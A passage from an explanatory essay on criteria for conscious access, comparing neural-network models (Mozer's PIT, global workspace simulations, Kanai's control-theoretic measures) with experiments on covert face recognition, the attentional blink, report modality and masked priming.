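The lecture suggests a better explanation of the effect of practice. If practice speeds up processing, a later pathway may respond before an intermediate result has become stable. The person would then stop being aware of that result, although their brain still computes it. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a learner who remembers that *doronico* means *leopard* by way of the word *door*. After enough practice, the learner may no longer notice thinking of *door*. The theory predicts that *door* still becomes active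 briefly, which an experimenter could look for with priming.

### Damaged face recognition as evidence for quality

People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise familiar faces after brain damage, but some of them show covert recognition, meaning that the faces still affect their responses. Colagrosso and Mozer describe a test in which patients judge whether a name is famous. They respond faster to "Bill Clinton" after seeing a photograph of Hillary Clinton, even though they cannot say who is in it. *Savings in Relearning Face—Name Associations as Evidence for "Covert Recognition" in Prosopagnosia* examines another test, in which some patients learn the correct names of once-familiar faces more easily than incorrect ones.

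One explanation is that face recognition works normally in these patients but has lost its link to awareness. Farah and colleagues proposed instead that the recognition system is damaged but not destroyed. They built a simple neural network for recognising faces and damaged the part that represents visual information. The damaged network could no longer identify faces, but it still showed covert recognition in three quite different tasks.

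This happens because the tasks need different amounts of information. To identify a face, the network has to single out one person from all those it has learned. But a degraded representation may still resemble the original enough to speed up the response to a related name or make an old association easier to relearn. The 2004 slopes show the same pattern, in which a rough output supports a coarse response but not a choice among many alternatives. The network has no separate system for awareness, so the difference between overt and covert recognition comes entirely from the quality of the representation.

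Other models can explain covert recognition without reducing the quality of the visual representation. In *Understanding covert recognition*, Burton, Young and colleagues modelled a patient, PH, who recognised no familiar faces but performed normally when tested indirectly. They reproduced PH's results on priming and interference tasks by changing one set of the model's connections. *Simulating face recognition* later compared this model with the one by Farah and colleagues. It concluded that Farah and colleagues' model could simulate only the data for which they created it, while Burton and colleagues' model usually passed tests beyond its original scope.

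The damaged network therefore shows that poor representation quality could produce covert recognition, but not that it does so in patients. This explanation also overlaps with the explanation that a connection is damaged. If damage weakens a connection without cutting it, a representation that is clear in one pathway will be faint in the next. An experimenter who measured only the second pathway would find poor quality, even though the fault was in the connection. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring the representation on both sides of the connection.

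### Confident errors and constant states

Low entropy shows that a pathway has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is right. When a viewer mistakes a Q for an O, the entropy can be as low as if the letter were an O. The viewer still has access to a representation of an O, so such errors don't count against the condition.

Settling on a wrong answer may also make later answers less accurate. The 1996 paper discusses an experiment in which Levy and Pashler showed people a degraded word and asked for a hurried answer, then a second answer with no time limit. The second answer was right 99% of the time after a correct first answer and 93% of the time after an incorrect one. Mathis and Mozer reproduced the pattern by forcing their network to settle early and then letting it continue. It ended up correct in 100% of the runs in which it had first settled correctly and in 90% of the others.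 Mathis and Mozer acknowledged that the human result might instead be due to a third factor that affects the accuracy of both answers.

A pathway stuck in one state is a more serious problem for the entropy condition. Suppose damage leaves a letter pathway permanently outputting O. Its entropy is zero and it is perfectly stable, so it passes both tests, but it carries no information about what is on the screen. Mathis and Mozer's network starts every simulation in a similar state, a stable rest state that represents the absence of meaningful input. They exclude it by counting only other stable states as conscious.

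A more general solution is to require mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the stimulus and Y is the pathway's output, then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output over many trials with different stimuli. H(Y given X) is the average entropy that remains once the stimulus is known.

Suppose O, Q, K and T appear equally often, and the pathway handles them all equally well. H(Y) is then 2 bits, and H(Y given X) is the entropy from the earlier example. The mutual information starts at 0 and rises to 0.3, 1.1 and 1.6 bits over the first three steps. For the pathway stuck on O, both entropies are zero, so the mutual information is zero. It is also zero for a pathway that settles firmly on a random letter each time, even though the entropy on any single trial is as low as possible.

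Mutual information describes how a pathway behaves over many trials, so a single mistake doesn't disqualify the pathway. But mutual information cannot replace the other requirements. A pathway that always reads O as Q and Q as O, with no other errors, still carries the full 2 bits because each output corresponds to exactly one stimulus. Yet a naming pathway with ordinary training would give the wrong name for both letters. The output must also be in a form that the receiving pathway has learned to use, which is probably why Mozer and colleagues prefer to speak of a representation's "familiarity" rather than its quality.

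The amount of information in a representation is a poor guide to whether it can drive a response for another reason. Processing can lose information about a stimulus but can never add any. The pattern of light on the retina therefore carries at least as much information about a word as any later representation does, yet nobody can use it directly to name the word. Recognition discards some of this information and makes the rest usable.

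Ji and colleagues use mutual information differently, measuring access by how much information a later state preserves about an earlier one. They object to Colagrosso and Mozer's definition of access as triggering the correct behaviour because it applies to one experience at a time. If the earlier state is a perceptual representation and the later state is a response, their measure captures both of Colagrosso and Mozer's conditions, since either a vague representation or a broken connection lowers it.

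The information measure makes access a matter of degree, as Block allowed, and makes it possible to compare quite different systems. But a low value doesn't show which condition failed, and the values for other responses can't be inferred from a high value for one. The two conditions are more useful for explaining why a person cannot report a word, while the information measure is more useful for stating how much information about the word reached the response.

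### Whether access requires discrete representations

Ji and colleagues also use attractors to explain why people can put only part of their experience into words. The basins of a network don't overlap, so they divide its possible states into separate groups. Once the network has settled, a word can label the attractor it has reached, but the differences between states in the same basin are lost.

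Reducing neural activity to a few discrete patterns need not lose much of the information a classifier can use to identify a sound. Ji and colleagues cite recordings by Bathellier and colleagues from the auditory cortex of mice, where small groups of neurons each had one, two or three patterns of response, with abrupt switches between them. A simple classifier identified the sound 86.2% of the time when given only each group's pattern, and 87.3% of the time when given the full recordings.

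Tianming Yang makes this conversion the defining feature of access. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, distinguishes two formats in the brain. Sensory and motor systems work with continuous quantities that vary smoothly with the world, whereas language, planning and logic use discrete symbols. Access requires a translation from one to the other, written as

T: N(x) → s

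Here N(x) is a neighbourhood of similar continuous states, and s is a single symbol. For example, the different patterns of activity that dogs produce all map to one symbol for *dog*. A reverse mapping turns symbols back into approximate sensory states, which Yang identifies with mental imagery. On this view, a person has access to a state when the continuous and symbolic formats are active together and the result is available for report.

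The translation closely resembles the clean-up in Mathis and Mozer's modules, and Yang suggests that the brain could carry it out through attractor-like dynamics. But Yang's requirement is stricter, because a representation could be stable, informative and connected to many response systems and still not count as accessed if it was continuous. Yang therefore predicts that broadcasting such a representation through a global workspace would not make it reportable.

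Under the proposal, when people report a stimulus, brain activity patterns for members of the same category should become more alike, while patterns for different categories should stay apart or move further apart. This change should be weaker when people fail to report the same stimulus. It should also lag behind the continuous representation by an interval that practice can shorten but not remove. Yang offers these predictions for future experiments and reports no new data on them.

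The most serious problem for a strict version of the proposal is that people can use graded information deliberately. Someone can turn a dial until a light matches one they have just seen, point to a shade between two named colours, or draw a line at a remembered angle. They can also reason about these responses, which vary more finely than any set of words. Yang might answer that the continuous state remains active alongside the symbol and supplies the detail. But then the person has access to the detail too, and it is unclear why access should depend on the symbol.

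A representation can be stable without being discrete. Ji and colleagues note that a network may have attractors along some dimensions and vary continuously along others. Such a network could hold a remembered angle steady without rounding it to the nearest category. The angle would then meet the sufficiency condition if it were precise enough and lasted long enough for the response, even though no symbol stood for it. Naming and logical reasoning probably require conversion to discrete categories, but a less demanding condition is enough for access in general.

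## Connection to arbitrary response pathways

A clear and lasting representation has no influence on behaviour if nothing carries it to the systems that respond. Van der Velde (2018), in *In Situ Representations and Access Consciousness in Neural Blackboard or Workspace Architectures*, discusses a thought experiment by Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett in which the brain area that represents colour still receives its normal input but can no longer send anything to the areas beyond it. When the person looks at a red apple, the area responds to red exactly as before, but the person cannot name the colour or point to it, and says that the apple is colourless. Whether they would still experience red is disputed, but they clearly have no access to the representation of it.

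Mathis and Mozer would count this person as aware of the red, since they required only a lasting output. In their 1995 paper, they gave no module special status, unlike theories such as Bernard Baars's, in which information must reach one particular module. They acknowledged that nobody could test their theory rigorously without an exact list of the brain's modules.

Colagrosso and Mozer's connection condition excludes the isolated colour area, and it too gives no module a special status. It leaves open the route from perception to response. The brain could link every perceptual pathway directly to every response pathway, or send everything through a shared stage. With 20 perceptual pathways and 30 response pathways, direct connection would take 600 links and a shared stage would take 50. But a shared stage creates a bottleneck if it can hold only one thing at a time.

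### The global workspace

Global workspace theory, which Baars published in 1988, proposes a shared stage of this kind. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache later proposed that the brain implements the workspace with neurons whose long axons link distant areas of the cortex. In a February lecture, Dehaene (2026) said that almost any automatic chain of processing can run unconsciously, and that the workspace evolved to select one relevant piece of information and broadcast it across the brain. Dehaene also identifies subjective experience with this global availability, a further claim that a criterion for access does not need.

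Van der Velde argues that a representation enters the workspace by gaining a temporary connection to it, while the representation itself stays where it is. The term "broadcast" suggests that the workspace receives and sends out copies, but on this account the representation of an apple is spread too widely over areas for vision, action and language to be copied. To represent a red apple, the brain opens a path between its existing representations of *red* and *apple*. The question "What colour is the apple?" then activates *apple*, activity follows the path to *red*, and *red* can drive a spoken word or a pointing movement.

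### How one target blocks another

The best-known simulation of the workspace concerns the attentional blink. In one version of the task, which Dehaene (2026) described in a March lecture, people watch a rapid stream of letters and report the circled ones. They often miss the second circled letter if it appears while they are still processing the first. *Good vibrations, bad vibrations*, a review of research on brain rhythms during the blink, reports that people miss the second target most often when it appears about 300 milliseconds after the first.

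Dehaene and colleagues simulated the blink in 2003 with a network of spiking neurons, which exchange brief pulses as real neurons do. The simulation works as follows:

1. The first target excites neurons in a low-level sensory area, and activity spreads up through a hierarchy of areas.
2. The higher areas, which represent regions such as the prefrontal cortex, send excitation back down. This strengthens the sensory activity, which in turn strengthens the input to the higher areas. The loop keeps the representation active after the target has gone and makes it available for many kinds of report.
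3. In the higher areas, the neurons that represent the first target inhibit those that represent other stimuli.
4. The second target arrives and excites its own sensory neurons. Activity spreads upwards, but the inhibited neurons at the top cannot send enough excitation back, so no loop forms and the activity dies away.
5. The loop for the first target fades and the inhibition ends. A target that arrives now can form a loop of its own.

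Because a loop either takes hold or collapses, the model predicts that people will either see the second target or miss it, with few cases in between. Dehaene and colleagues found this pattern in people's ratings of how visible the target was. But the blink affects more than whether a letter gets in. In the March lecture, Dehaene cites an experiment by Vul and colleagues in which the blink also delayed people's selection of the second letter and made it less precise in time.

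A network's own activity can also block a stimulus. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux (2005) simulated a similar network that could enter a self-sustaining state without sensory input and block a stimulus while in that state. They compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to notice something obvious.

In these simulations, an adequate stimulus can still fail to gain access because the shared stage is occupied. This supports the connection condition, but the failure isn't only one of connection, since the feedback that connects the second target to the higher areas would also have strengthened and prolonged its representation. An experimenter who finds only a weak trace of a missed target therefore cannot tell whether the weakness caused the failure or resulted from it.

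### Ignition in a model of the macaque cortex

Workspace theorists use *ignition* to mean the sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity by which information enters the workspace. Dehaene, Changeux and Naccache describe it in *The Global Neuronal Workspace Model of Conscious Access* as late, sustained firing that encodes one representation and inhibits the rest.

The 2003 network was small, and its areas formed a simple hierarchy. In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (2025), Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues modeled 40 areas of the macaque cortex, with connection strengths taken from anatomical tracing. They injected a weak current into the model's primary visual cortex for 50 milliseconds and tracked how far the activity spread.

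Activity in the visual cortex rose roughly in proportion to the current and soon fell back. In many trials, activity in the prefrontal and parietal areas jumped to a high level at about 200 milliseconds and stayed there. In the others, it rose briefly or not at all. The researchers counted a trial as a detection if activity remained high in area 9/46d of the prefrontal cortex. A stronger current made detection more likely but did not produce half-ignited states. With the same current, detections and misses differed only in the network's random noise.

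To explain the jump, the researchers reduced the model to a single area. Without a stimulus, its excitation has two stable levels, near 0 and near 0.5, and an unstable level at about 0.2 that acts as a threshold. The stimulus temporarily removes the low stable level and the threshold, so excitation starts to climb towards the high level. This change in the number of stable levels is called a bifurcation. When the stimulus ends, the low level and the threshold return. If noise has left the excitation at 0.22 by then, it climbs to 0.5, but if noise has left it at 0.18, it falls back to 0.

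The full model also relies on two types of glutamate receptor. Fast AMPA receptors carry the signal forward to the prefrontal cortex, and slow NMDA receptors help feedback sustain the activity. The model worked only if the ratio of NMDA to AMPA receptors was higher in sensory areas than in association areas. Measurements in macaque brain tissue confirmed this pattern, which is good evidence that the mechanism is biologically realistic.

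The model is weaker evidence about what access requires. The researchers defined detection by sustained prefrontal activity, so the simulation cannot show that report depends on that activity. Detecting that something appeared is also a simple task, so the model does not test whether the ignited areas carry enough detail to name a letter. The connection condition does not require ignition either, because a link that strengthened gradually would satisfy it equally well, provided the representation could drive the response.

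### What "arbitrary" requires

An arbitrary response can mean one that somebody has made up, such as pressing the left key for small numbers, or it can mean any response at all. Only the second meaning gives a plausible criterion for access. Dehaene's *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* reviews an experiment in which people pressed one key for numbers above five and another for numbers below it. The experimenters assigned the keys at random and swapped them halfway through. A masked digit that people did not report seeing came just before each visible number, and people responded faster when both fell on the same side of five. The masked digit had therefore influenced a response that existed only because of the instructions, so a connection to one made-up response is not enough for access.

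Shea (2012), in *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, defines access in the wider sense. A person has access to information if they have a mechanism for making information directly available to a wide range of behaviours, and it is currently doing so with this information. Shea contrasts this with information that only one kind of behaviour can use. For example, the visual system encodes an object's precise location to guide a reaching hand, but other systems may be unable to use that information.

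Shea argues that the different signs of access share a common mechanism because they usually occur together. Someone who can report a red cube can usually also point to it, plan around it and remember it later. If each response had an independent link to perception, this agreement would be a coincidence. Shea allows exceptions where a response system is itself disabled, as in aphasia.

It is less clear how wide the range of response pathways has to be. Requiring "many" pathways doesn't specify the range, because the count depends on how one divides them up. For example, pressing a key with the left hand and pressing it with the right could count as one pathway or two. One can avoid this problem by asking only whether the representation could drive whichever available pathway a task needs.

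If a representation counts as access conscious when it could drive arbitrary responses, "could" needs a limit. In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, the philosopher Tim Bayne discusses the same difficulty for the idea that conscious states are ones a person can report. Requiring that the person be able to report the state right now is too strict, because they may be distracted, but requiring only a general capacity to make such reports is too weak, because it reveals little about the person's current state.

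A link from a representation to a response system may already be open, may be closed but quick to open, or may need weeks of training. For access, a closed link can reasonably count if it can open before the representation fades. In PIT, less than 1% of a perceptual trace remains after 100 milliseconds, so a link that took half a second to open would be useless. The letters in Sperling's experiment evidently lasted long enough for the tone to direct people to the right row. The connection condition thus depends partly on how long the representation lasts, which is also part of the sufficiency condition.

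### When different responses disagree

In an experiment published in 1993, Anthony Marcel found that different responses to the same stimulus differed in accuracy. They should be about equally accurate if one shared stage supplied every response pathway equally well. *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (Marcel, 1994) describes the procedure. In each trial, a barely visible light either did or did not come on during a one-second interval. Ten people had to answer quickly by blinking, pressing a button and speaking. In some blocks of trials they reported whether they were aware of the light, and in others they guessed whether it had come on.

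In some trials, people signalled with a finger that they had seen the light while saying aloud that they had not. They noticed the contradiction only when they could answer at leisure. In one pair of report blocks, they blinked "yes" on 77.5% of trials with a light and 30% of trials without one, compared with 57.5% and 40% for spoken answers. The same pattern appeared when people used only one kind of response in each block.

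Hulme, Roulston and Overgaard (2023), in *Does report modality modulate psychophysical sensitivity?*, give the mean sensitivities, d′, from Marcel's study:

| Response | Reporting awareness | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | 0.91 | 2.07 |
| Button press | 0.85 | 1.76 |
| Spoken answer | 0.18 | 1.52 |

Marcel concluded that a person may have several "reporters", each with its own degree of access to a single experience. The difference in sensitivity between response types is much stronger evidence for this than their occasional disagreement. If blinks and spoken answers each signalled "yes" on 60% of trials with a light, and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 48% of those trials even with equally good access.

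A fixed amount of added noise in the connection between vision and speech cannot explain the difference in sensitivity in both the report and guessing blocks. To lower d′ from 0.91 to 0.18 in the report blocks, the speech pathway would have to add noise about five times as large as the noise already affecting the blinks, compared with only about 0.9 times as large in the guessing blocks. The instruction to report awareness must therefore have changed how people used the signal, unless practice did. Practice is a possible explanation because, in the results that Marcel tabulates, the guessing blocks came last, and people had already improved between the earlier and later report blocks.

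It is also uncertain whether the effect is real. Hulme and colleagues note that Marcel published no statistical tests and too little information for others to calculate them. They compared hand and eye responses in nine people and found the data only about twice as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, which is too little evidence to settle the question. Their reanalysis of four earlier experiments was also inconclusive. However, none of these experiments closely repeated Marcel's study. The new one did not include speech, and participants waited at least a second before responding. They also detected about 90% of the stimuli, so the task was much easier than Marcel's.

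Hulme and colleagues cite patients with damage to the right side of the brain who were worse at detecting stimuli on their left when they pressed a key than when they spoke. This is the reverse of Marcel's ordering, so speech is not always the poorest route. In another study, patients who tended to overlook one side of space reported more stimuli with the left hand than with the right. Their sensitivity was the same for both hands, so they were probably just more willing to answer "yes" with the left.

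If Marcel's result holds up, it makes access harder to describe as a single yes-or-no state, though it doesn't refute the connection condition. A light that can drive a blink but not a spoken answer is available to one pathway, but by the full criterion it is not accessed, because it cannot drive arbitrary responses. An experimenter who recorded only blinks would conclude that it was accessed, so a test of access should include several quite different responses.

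### A mathematical description of the workspace

Global workspace theory does not provide a way to identify the workspace in a given network. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, tries to supply one using control theory, the mathematics of how inputs drive a system and how its state affects its outputs. The method takes any group of nodes in a network as a candidate workspace and treats everything else as its surroundings. If z is the state of the candidate, u the input from the surroundings and y the output to them, then

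z(t+1) = A z(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C z(t)

The matrix B describes how the surroundings drive the candidate, A how activity changes inside it, and C how it affects the surroundings. Two further matrices follow from these:

- The reachability matrix, R = [B, AB, A²B, …], shows which states of the candidate the surroundings can produce, and how strongly.
- The observability matrix, O, stacks C, CA, CA² and so on. It shows which states of the candidate make a difference to the surroundings.

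Their product, H = OR, describes activity that enters the candidate and comes out again, and excludes activity that bypasses it. The singular values of H measure the strength of each independent route through the candidate.

Being easy to reach and having strong effects are not enough if they involve different states. Suppose a candidate has two units with no link between them. The surroundings drive the first unit with a strength of 3, and the second unit drives the surroundings with a strength of 2. The candidate could in principle transmit with a strength of 3 × 2 = 6, but it actually transmits nothing. If the output came from the first unit instead, the full 6 would pass through. Kanai calls the potential figure capacity and the fraction achieved alignment, so

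total strength of transmission = capacity × alignment

Alignment is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Effective dimensionality measures how many independent routes the candidate provides. Each singular value is divided by their total to give a share p_i, and

D = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum is 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9. The candidate has three routes, but one is so dominant that together they count as fewer than two equal routes. Three equal singular values would give 3, and a single route would give 1.

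The last measure, routed breadth, applies a similar formula to pairs of specialised systems, with one as the source of the activity and the other as its target. Four systems make 16 pairs, counting each system paired with itself. Breadth is 1 if the candidate carries activity equally across all 16 pairs and 1/16 if it serves only one. This comes close to measuring what "arbitrary" means, although Kanai sets no minimum for access and leaves open which of the four measures matter.

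### Why a hub, a receiver and a broadcaster fail

Kanai tested the measures on an artificial network of 64 nodes. The network contained four specialised modules, a group of four nodes designed to act as a workspace, and several groups that only partly resembled a workspace.

| Group | Capacity | Alignment | Effective dimensionality | Routed breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 3.699 | 0.978 | 3.839 | 0.934 |
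| Hub | 2.882 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.926 |
| Pure receiver | 0.112 | 0.965 | 3.477 | 0.860 |
| Pure broadcaster | 0.146 | 0.899 | 3.399 | 0.701 |
| Two receivers and two broadcasters | 2.775 | 0.145 | 2.961 | 0.825 |

The hub has strong links to every module, but its nodes share almost the same inputs and outputs. Different signals therefore produce nearly the same output pattern, which varies with the strength of the signal but hardly at all with its content. Such a hub could help a person detect that something had appeared, but not name it.

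The pure receiver, like the isolated colour area, takes in plenty of information but sends almost none back. The pure broadcaster affects every module, but the modules have almost no influence over what it sends, so it cannot pass on what they represent. Capacity depends on both input and output, so it is close to zero for both groups.

A group that combines receivers with broadcasters is a more misleading case, because it has strong inputs and strong outputs but almost nothing passes between them. On a simpler measure, which assessed access in each direction separately, this group scored higher than the real workspace (4.107 versus 3.074). Measuring alignment reveals the weak link between its inputs and outputs.

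Kanai multiplied the measures into a single index and calculated it for all 635,376 possible groups of four nodes. The designed workspace ranked first, and a simplified search recovered it exactly in 45 of 50 newly generated networks. These results show that the calculation finds the kind of group it was meant to find, but they do not show that the brain contains such a group or that access depends on one, because Kanai built the workspace to have the properties that raise the index.

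Kanai also describes ignition in these terms. In another simulation, the sending and receiving units were in place, but a gate between them was closed. Capacity was already substantial, yet almost nothing got through until the gate opened and alignment rose. The simulation distinguishes a possible link from an active one, a distinction the word "arbitrary" leaves unclear. Kanai does not explain what opens such a gate for a particular task or how one content wins the competition with others.

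### Diverse routes and a clear representation

The sufficiency condition requires low entropy, and a workspace requires high effective dimensionality. These requirements are compatible, even though the two quantities have nearly the same formula, because the entropy is that of one representation at one moment, while effective dimensionality applies to everything the workspace could carry.

Suppose a workspace has four equally strong routes, one each for the letters O, Q, K and T, so its effective dimensionality is 4. When an O appears, the perceptual pathway gives O a probability of 0.94. The entropy is only 0.4 bits, so the representation clearly selects one of the four possibilities. With only one route, the representation could be just as clear, but all four letters would have to share the same signal.

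### Recordings from anaesthetised macaques

Kanai also used the measures to compare wakefulness with deep anaesthesia from ketamine and medetomidine in four macaques. The data came from existing recordings that covered 11 days and were made with electrodes on the surface of the brain. Kanai fitted a model that predicted activity 25 milliseconds ahead, then examined groups of three, four or five channels.

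Brain activity became much more predictable under anaesthesia, with the median share of variation explained by the model rising from 25% to 89%. For groups of four channels, the total strength of transmission rose to 2.13 times its waking value and capacity rose to 2.36 times, while alignment fell to 0.91 times. Alignment fell modestly at every group size. Effective dimensionality fell clearly only in groups of five channels, to 0.91 times its waking value. The estimates of routed breadth were too uncertain to establish a fall.

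The single index that had picked out the artificial workspace was misleading here. It rose to between 1.8 and 2.3 times its waking value, because the gain in strength outweighed the losses elsewhere. If the index measured access, deeply anaesthetised monkeys would have more access than waking ones. Strong, regular slow waves can make brain areas highly predictable from one another without making varied information available to them.

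Kanai presents the analysis as a trial of the method, not a test of global workspace theory. The groups with the highest scores were spread over frontal, parietal and temporal areas, as the theory would suggest, but their exact membership varied between days and animals. The fitted links are predictive and may not be direct causal connections. Slow waves alone may also explain part of the result, and Kanai proposes checking this with artificial signals that have the same rhythms.

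Anaesthesia also changes the animal's whole state, so the comparison cannot show what differs when a waking animal detects one stimulus and misses another. Kanai suggests studying that difference with masking and the attentional blink. During the attentional blink, the formulation predicts that the network carrying the first target will briefly have less aligned capacity or fewer routes available for the second, even if early sensory processing of the second target is intact.

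## Masked priming as a test of the two conditions

Masked priming tests the sufficiency condition more directly than the connection condition, because a mask weakens or shortens a representation but leaves the pathways connected. On Colagrosso and Mozer's account, brief activity is enough for priming, but naming also requires the representation to last. They simulated two masked priming experiments in 2004. Mathis and Mozer had already simulated two older ones, on ambiguous words and detecting a hidden square.

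### Pictures that people could not name

Bar and Biederman (1998), in *Subliminal Visual Priming*, showed 32 people line drawings of everyday objects for about 47 milliseconds each, followed by a mask designed for that drawing. People tried to name the object, guessing if necessary, and then chose from four names. For a hammer, the choices were *hammer*, *nail*, *scissors* and *dog*. Nails belong to the same category as hammers, and people in pilot tests had mistaken the hammer for scissors. Nobody told the participants that the objects would return about 15 minutes and 20 pictures later.

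People named 13.5% of the drawings on the first presentation and 34.5% when the same drawings returned in the same place. Naming of control objects, which were new each time, rose by only 4 percentage points over the experiment. People again named every drawing they had named the first time, so the 21-point gain came entirely from drawings they had missed, about 24% of which they named on the second attempt.

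The priming depended on the picture rather than its name. In the later block, a repeated drawing had an advantage over control drawings of 17 points when it appeared in the same place and 8 points when it appeared in a different place. A different drawing with the same name, such as a kitchen chair after an office chair, had no advantage. Bar and Biederman suggest that the learning took place at an intermediate stage of vision, where each neuron covers a moderately large part of the visual field. Consistent with this, *Localizing the cortical region mediating visual awareness of object identity* (Bar and Biederman, 1999) reports a follow-up experiment in which priming occurred only when the picture stayed within the same quarter of the visual field.

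To simulate the 1998 experiment, Colagrosso and Mozer gave PIT 50 object names and 900 visual patterns, which covered two shapes for each object in nine positions. Each drawing stayed on for 50 steps, which activated the perceptual pathway enough to strengthen the association for that drawing but was usually too short to produce the name. The stronger association sped up perception on the next presentation, so PIT more often produced the name in time. As in the human data, the gains were largest for the same drawing in the same place, smaller when it moved, and close to zero for a different drawing.

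When naming failed, people chose the right name 28.5% of the time and the model did so 26.1% of the time; chance was 25%. On the second presentation, both scored below chance after failed naming, at 20.0% for people and 23.5% for the model, probably because the alternatives were similar. Someone who has just mistaken a hammer for scissors will tend to choose *scissors*.

The choice of alternatives also affects what we can conclude from a score near chance. When Colagrosso and Mozer gave the model unrelated alternatives, it scored significantly above chance. Its representation was too poor to separate a hammer from scissors but good enough to separate a hammer from a dog. By the full criterion, the drawing still counts as unaccessed because it could not support naming or a difficult choice, although it could support an easier one.

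### Fragments that outweigh the whole word

If a masked stimulus produces only a rough representation, familiar parts of a word might affect a response before the whole word does. Abrams and Greenwald (2000) found this effect in *Parts Outweigh the Whole (Word) in Unconscious Analysis of Meaning*. Twelve students first classified 24 clearly visible words as pleasant or unpleasant, eight times each. They then classified the same words with a masked prime shown for 33 milliseconds before each one. They had to answer within a 133-millisecond window centred about 400 milliseconds after the visible word appeared. This narrow window caused many errors, and the primes could influence which errors the students made.

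The researchers measured this influence with effective valence:

effective valence = share of unpleasant words called pleasant − share of pleasant words called unpleasant

A pleasant prime should raise this figure and an unpleasant one should lower it. The difference between the two kinds of prime was 0.33 for practised words and still 0.26 for nonwords made from practised fragments, such as HULIP (from HUMOR and TULIP) and BIUT (from BILE and SMUT).

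In another experiment, with 34 students, the fragments formed real words opposite in meaning to the practised words they came from. TUMOR, made from TULIP and HUMOR, acted as a pleasant prime, and SMILE, made from SMUT and BILE, acted as an unpleasant one. In a final experiment, words that shared little with the practised words produced no significant priming, although they did in a separate group of students who had practised them.

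PIT can explain these results through similarity and practice. Suppose that practice has raised the associations for TULIP and HUMOR to 9, while the association for TUMOR is 3. TUMOR has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other two words, which are unrelated to each other. With no diffusion and no other words, one step of seeing TUMOR gives that word a probability of 0.40 and the two pleasant words 0.30 each, so the pleasant words together lead by 0.60 to 0.40. After five steps, TUMOR is at 0.68 and leads. An early mask therefore leaves the pleasant interpretation ahead, while a clearly visible TUMOR should prime in the opposite direction.

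Klauer, Eder and colleagues (2007) describe two other explanations of priming by fragments. People may learn to associate the fragments themselves with a response, or classifying the practised words repeatedly may leave their representations so active that a fragment can trigger them. PIT is closer to the second explanation, although its main mechanism is a lasting change in association, not lasting activity.

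The unpractised words are a problem for PIT. Each appeared 18 times as a masked prime but never had a measurable effect, whereas a single masked exposure helped people name a drawing later. PIT might account for this if the masked exposures made the words easier to perceive but did not strengthen their links to the judgement. An experimenter could test this explanation by asking people afterwards to identify the words from a brief flash. If it is correct, they should identify these words more often than comparable new ones.

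### Ambiguous words and their two meanings

In an experiment Marcel published in 1980, people saw three words and decided whether the last was a real word. The middle word was ambiguous, like PALM, and the first provided a context. When the last word was TREE, LEAF favoured the meaning of PALM that fitted it, while HAND favoured the other meaning. The ambiguous word appeared either for 500 milliseconds or for about 10 milliseconds with a mask.

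Mathis and Mozer simulated this experiment in 1996, and Mozer and colleagues presented another simulation in the 2004 lecture. The table gives people's response times in milliseconds and the models' in processing cycles.

| Target related to | People, visible | People, masked | 1996 model, visible | 1996 model, masked | 2004 model, visible | 2004 model, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning that fits the context | 499 | 511 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 224 | 238 |
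| Other meaning | 547 | 520 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 252 | 242 |
| Neither meaning | 541 | 548 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 257 | 254 |

When people saw the ambiguous word, it sped up their responses only to targets that fitted the context. When a mask hid the word, they also responded 28 milliseconds faster to targets related to its other meaning. The faster responses to targets that fitted the context are harder to interpret, because the context word LEAF could have primed the target TREE directly.

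In the 1996 network, each meaning was an attractor, and activity near an attractor strengthened that attractor. The context word had already strengthened meanings related to it. A visible PALM kept driving the network until it settled on the favoured meaning, which then received most of the strengthening. In the masked condition, the input stopped after five cycles. By then the network had partly activated both meanings but settled on neither, and it returned to its rest state. This partial activation strengthened both meanings slightly, so the network reached a target related to either one sooner.

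Mathis and Mozer concluded that a person must select one meaning before becoming aware of the word, because the network becomes stable only after it selects one meaning. Marcel's results show that selection and awareness occur together, but not which comes first. Mathis and Mozer also predicted that a stronger context would reduce masked priming of the other meaning.

Rohaut, Alario and colleagues retested Marcel's result with French words in *Unconscious semantic processing of polysemous words is not automatic* (2016). In their first experiment, with 32 people, masked ambiguous words primed neither meaning. They then tested 48 people with weaker masks and showed the context word for 700 milliseconds instead of 200. A visible ambiguous word sped up responses by 14 milliseconds when the target fitted the context, and had no effect when the target was related to the other meaning. A masked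 word had no reliable effect overall. It appeared to prime the meaning that fitted the context only among people who used their right hand to answer "word", a pattern the researchers had not predicted.

The lack of priming for the other meaning fits Mathis and Mozer's prediction if the context was strong. Marcel's result would also fit if the context was weaker. But Mathis and Mozer's theory provides no independent way to measure the strength of a context. Testing the prediction requires an experiment that varies only the context.

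The timing of Marcel's experiment is another reason to doubt his result. Bar and Biederman note that Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) found masked priming by a word's meaning only if the target appeared within 100 milliseconds of the prime. Marcel's target appeared at least 610 milliseconds after the masked word. Rohaut and colleagues shortened the interval to about 100 milliseconds, which should have made masked priming easier to find.

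### Fast detection and deliberate control

Fehrer and Raab's detection task tests the same difference between brief activity and a lasting representation, although it did not involve priming in the usual sense. People responded to the first square after about 160 milliseconds, whether or not the squares that followed on either side made it invisible. Mathis and Mozer simulated delays of 5, 35 and 60 cycles between the first square and the outer two. At the shortest delay, the perceptual module settled on a solid bar. At the middle delay, it settled only on the outer squares, and at the longest, it settled on the central square and then the outer ones. People report the same sequence of percepts as the real delay increases.

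Simulated detection took 54, 51 and 51 cycles at these delays. The response module added up all the activity it received, so the first burst could trigger a response before the perceptual module had settled into a stable state.

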